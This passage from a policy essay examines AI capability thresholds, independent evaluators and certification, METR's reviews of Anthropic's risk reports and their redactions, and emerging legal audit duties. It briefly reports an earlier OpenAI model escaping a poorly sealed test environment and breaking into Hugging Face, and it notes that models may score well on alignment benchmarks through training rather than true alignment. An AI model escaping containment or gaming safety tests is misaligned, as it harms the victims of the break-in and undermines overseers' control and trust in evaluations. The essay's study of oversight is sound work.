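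All three companies write their own thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and the company's leaders decide, as Aguilera Briones notes. A company is usually tempted to find that its model falls just short of a threshold, because crossing it brings costs and delays. Competitors' behaviour can add to this temptation. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

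### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The threshold counts as met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

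This would fail as a claim about a system, because it doesn't refer to a particular system and no test of a current model could confirm it. But a threshold that triggers precautions has a different purpose from a label used to settle an argument. Suppose stronger protection against theft takes nine months to build, and a dangerous capability will appear in six. A company that waits until it observes the capability will be unprotected for nine months, while one that starts building today, based on its forecast, will be unprotected for three.

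The weakness is that an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. A developer could declare a threshold met early to look responsible, or to impress investors with its rapid progress, and investors are the main readers of a filing for a share sale. It could also delay an inconvenient declaration by forecasting less progress. Anthropic has some reason to be accurate, because misleading statements in such a filing can have legal consequences. The evaluator METR had also estimated days earlier, from internal data, that the company's progress had sped up. Anthropic could make future decisions like this easier to judge by publishing the forecast behind them, with a date and a result that would show it to be wrong.

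### The cost of a wrong decision

How much evidence a decision needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of declaring a level too early and M the cost of missing it. If p is the probability that the system has reached the level, declaring it is the cheaper choice on average when

p > F/(F + M).

If missing a dangerous capability would be 50 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, a developer should take precautions once the probability that the system has the capability exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the furniture shop wants to dismiss its staff because a supplier says its agent is AGI, dismissing them wrongly is the worse mistake. If that would cost four times as much as keeping them unnecessarily, the shop should wait until it is at least 80% sure the supplier is right.

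Evidence that a system might have reached a level can justify safeguards without proving that it has. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability should therefore not use that statement in an advertisement as proof that its model has it.

False alarms still matter in safety. Brockman told Stratechery that the instinct to restrict access to models with strong cyber abilities had deprived defenders of time they could have spent securing their systems. He has an obvious interest in releasing models, but the point is sound, because attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find security holes. A staged release like Astra's reduces this delay by giving defenders access first. Missing a dangerous ability is harder to undo than a false alarm, because a developer can loosen its safeguards later but can't recall a model that somebody has stolen or published.

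### Harm or general intelligence as the basis for rules

A regulator could attach duties to specific dangerous capabilities or to a general level such as AGI. A developer can infer a remedy from a test result showing a specific capability, but not from a finding that the model is AGI. For example, if a model can find unknown software vulnerabilities, its developer can restrict who uses it for that and warn the software's owners.

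General levels may also take effect too late, as the pandemic example from Hendrycks and colleagues suggests. OpenAI placed Astra at its critical threshold for cybersecurity while researchers were still arguing over what AGI meant. Aguilera Briones, whose framework is meant to settle claims of AGI, accepts that work on catastrophic capabilities can go ahead without a definition of AGI.

The strongest argument for general levels is that a list of dangerous capabilities includes only those that people have thought of. A system that can learn almost any skill may do harm in a way that no threshold covers. The disasters that thresholds describe have not happened, so developers base the thresholds mostly on scenarios, which may be wrong.

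Thresholds can also miss harm that depends as much on where a model runs as on the model itself. TechSpot attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face to an earlier OpenAI model, which OpenAI had not placed at the critical threshold. The model got out because its test environment was less sealed than OpenAI believed. A rule about secure testing would have helped more than raising or lowering the threshold.

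A label like AGI would not have helped either, but a measure of general capability could still be used to trigger further testing. A regulator might require a developer to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, and to look for new ones, whenever a model's score on a broad index rises by a set amount. The index could be fairly crude, because a false alarm would lead only to an extra round of testing, and the developer's further duties would depend on the results.

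## Independent evaluation and certification

How far a test result can be trusted depends on who produced it and on what terms. A regulator would learn little from extra tests if the developer designed them, ran them and chose which results to publish. An outside evaluator has less reason to be lenient, but usually depends on the developer for access to the model and its records.

### Who tests, and what each can conclude

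| Assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness | What it can properly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows how it trained the model and can test it first | Gains from a good result | What its own tests found, and on which version |
| Third-party evaluator | Does not profit from selling the system | Usually needs the developer's permission | Whether the evidence it saw supports the developer's claim |
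| Government institute | Can use secret knowledge and compare several developers' models | Often relies on voluntary agreements, and governments have aims of their own | Whether a system has an ability that matters for public safety |
| Accredited certification body | Another organisation checks its competence | Can check only what a written standard requires | Whether a company or product met the standard at the time of the audit |

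Government institutes are most useful where the test itself is sensitive. A private evaluator would struggle to write a good test of nuclear weapons design, because the people who could mark the answers are not allowed to discuss them. A government institute has no reason to check whether a furniture shop's AI assistant knows the returns policy.

Nonprofit and government assessors also work together. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU.

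All four find it easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One successful break-in is enough to prove the ability, but a model may fail repeatedly only because the testers chose poor prompts.

### What a certificate covers

The certificates that AI companies advertise are often for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. The standard covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, who is responsible for what, and how it assesses risks, handles incidents and corrects mistakes. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of the records. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.

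Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund agent holds such a certificate. The supplier set a target of 80% correct refunds, measured 82%, recorded the result and reviewed it with managers. The shop would never accept 18 wrong refunds in a hundred, but the auditor may have no grounds for complaint, because the supplier kept good records and met its own target.

Timing is another reason not to treat the certificate as evidence of capability. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, long before it built Claude Fable 5.2, so the auditors could not have assessed what that model can do.

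A product can be certified when people agree on what it is for. Before a company can sell software for reading X-rays in the EU, it generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. The notified body examines the evidence that the software works for its stated medical purpose. A comparable certificate for a general-purpose model would have to specify a purpose, a version, a harness and a pass mark, and would cover only a small part of what customers do with the model.

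### Access is not evidence

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure these commitments produce useful evaluation results.

The warning in Brookings' title is right, because access is only one of four conditions for a credible result. The evaluator also needs independence from the developer, the competence to interpret what it sees, and the freedom to disclose enough for others to judge its conclusions. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, an accountant with full access and no ties to the company might not notice a badly designed experiment. A skilled researcher might notice the problem but keep quiet because they own shares in the company.

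A competent evaluator can find flaws in a developer's evidence that would be missed by merely confirming that the evidence exists. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

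The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026. The letter lists five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

1. **Independence.** The companies do not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
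2. **Different viewpoints.** Companies take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, through a process with a time limit.
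4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can reach unflattering conclusions without facing a lawsuit or losing their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data and conversations with staff as the senior employees who assess risks for the company.

Evaluators' competence is addressed mainly through a call for "deep relevant technical expertise", with no way of checking it. Anthropic also lists expertise among its requirements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An accreditation scheme could check evaluators' expertise, but its examiners would first need to agree on what a good evaluation of a frontier model looks like.

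### What evaluators should report

A government institute needs to know what evaluators in other countries did before it can trust their reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes the minimum that evaluators should disclose. Most of it matches the international network's guidance on recording the purpose, method, settings and margin of error. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

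ISED recommends openness by default, with three main exceptions: dangerous material such as instructions for weapons, methods of getting round a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. It also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. For a dangerous test, the public might get a general description, while a trusted government institute gets detailed results and the developer learns exactly which weaknesses to repair.

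### Who pays the evaluators and who hires them

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are themselves too close to the industry. One reason given is shared donors, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Another is that people move between evaluators, foundations and AI companies. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

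The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets operating conditions for third-party evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several gaps in the standard. The employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, consulted for it in the past or are waiting for a job offer from it. AEF-1 also allows a competitor of the developer to control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses the ownership. Most seriously, it can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

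These ties do not show that anyone has softened a finding, and METR's May review was unflattering. Many of the people who can test frontier models learned how at AI companies or at organisations that the same donors fund, so a ban on all past connections would shrink a small pool of experts. But a disclosure rule and a waiting period would easily close the gaps concerning recent jobs and pending offers.

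AI companies still choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back an incentive to please them. Bak-Coleman notes that embedding evaluators in AI companies resembles the use of resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants. Those inspectors, however, work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant's owner cannot replace them with more agreeable ones. A regulator could likewise assign evaluators to AI companies and pay them from a levy on all developers, which would remove most of the incentive to please any one company.

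### Three reviews on different terms

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed considerably within weeks. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the company's August risk report, on models that might act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

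A developer's veto over publication can weaken the evidence from even the reviews it allows to be published. Suppose a careful review is favourable 90% of the time when a model is safe and 30% of the time when it is not, and the reader initially thinks both are equally likely. One favourable review raises the chance that the model is safe to 75%. But if the developer had quietly commissioned three independent reviews and published only a favourable one, an unsafe model would get at least one favourable review 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so the reader should be only 60% confident that the model is safe. Developers could avoid this doubt by announcing every review when they commission it.

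On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), but it can still demand redactions.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

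METR published its most important assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

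The access was broad but had limits. The data METR saw included forecasts for a future model, according to METR quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR could check Anthropic's reasoning about the scores but did not measure them again. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

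Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

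Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

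In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

News coverage did not always report this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks, a limit METR considered important because it did not know how far the gains carried over to other work.

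### What the August report had left out

METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

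The public sentence would have been accurate whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, so a reader could not tell how close the company was to a point that might call for new precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, although it based the decision on forecasts.

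An outsider who saw only the public report could not have found the discrepancy. This is the best argument from this case for giving evaluators private access, even when they cannot publish everything they see.

### The redactions

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

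Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

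Anthropic's reason is plausible. A competitor that learned which bottlenecks Anthropic had removed could remove its own, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should not want that. But the same reason could justify hiding almost any detail of how a company trains its models, and Anthropic alone decided where it applied. The Forum's letter would not settle the dispute, because it permits redactions that protect critical intellectual property but names nobody to decide what is critical.

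ISED's idea of giving different readers different levels of detail offers a way to check redacted assessments. A government institute could read the full assessment under a duty of confidentiality, then state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

Until something like that happens, readers have good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that its speed has doubled. The published analyses all suggested some acceleration, but the lowest estimate was only a factor of 1.1. Confidence in a figure near two depends mainly on trusting METR.

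METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, and received an offer but turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which is more than AEF-1 requires if Bak-Coleman reads the standard correctly. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it had no comparable remedy for that risk.

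### How common standards help and hinder evaluators

An evaluator negotiating alone with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is in a weak position. Common terms help because the evaluator can refuse to give the company a veto by pointing out that its peers would refuse too. The Forum lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. Shared methods also let evaluators repeat one another's tests, and a shared reporting template makes a missing margin of error obvious.

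Evaluating several companies on common terms can also make them comparable. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could release. A company that refused to take part would stand out, which gives the others some protection against a competitor that discloses less.

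Developers can train for a standardised test if they know what it contains. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage this kind of gaming. It wants evaluators to withhold a large share of their questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar examples.

Slow revision is another problem. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double nine times in the three years a committee might need to agree on a test. A test designed for models that can complete one-hour tasks would then be used on models that can complete tasks about 500 hours long. Committees can reduce this problem by putting the tasks in a separate list that experts update every few months.

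The companies being tested also help write the rules. They know their systems best, and a standard written without them would probably contain requirements that nobody could carry out. But they can afford to send staff to every meeting, which a small evaluator cannot. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company facing a lawsuit might cite a favourable assessment that never examined the kind of harm in question.

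Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the science is ready for auditors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. An auditor also needs a clear claim to check, and companies rarely make one. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science and about evaluators' independence.

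Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control, where a pass mark today would give false confidence. It is weaker for abilities that testers can observe directly, such as finding a software vulnerability. It also suggests that companies would first publish their evidence in a common form, and standards bodies would set limits once researchers had learned which evidence predicts trouble.

### From voluntary terms to legal duties

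The science of AI evaluation is not yet settled. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries still want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

OpenAI has asked for binding rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and will support state laws until Congress acts. Rules based on capabilities would apply mainly to OpenAI and its closest competitors. A single national law would also be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than fifty state laws. Neither point makes the proposal bad, but how demanding it is will depend on the details, especially who sets the capability thresholds and who runs the tests.

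OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's support for the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible between companies, countries and suppliers. If the foundation succeeds, a developer could prepare one set of evidence for several regulators. The risk is that companies will base the common standard on their existing practices, so that it requires only what all of them already do.

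On the government side, the UK's AI Security Institute is working towards common methods through joint guidance from the ten-member international network it coordinates. The network's members can compare findings on models from competing companies, but the guidance is not binding.

The EU has gone furthest in turning such methods into duties. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to include adversarial testing. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice commit to making their evaluations valid and reproducible, eliciting the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and giving qualified teams enough time, computing power and access. They report the results to the European AI Office,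 with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can therefore see examples of what a model did, which readers of METR's redacted assessment could not.

Signatories also have to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it means the shortage weakens the legal protection. Governments that want outside testing will probably have to pay to train evaluators.
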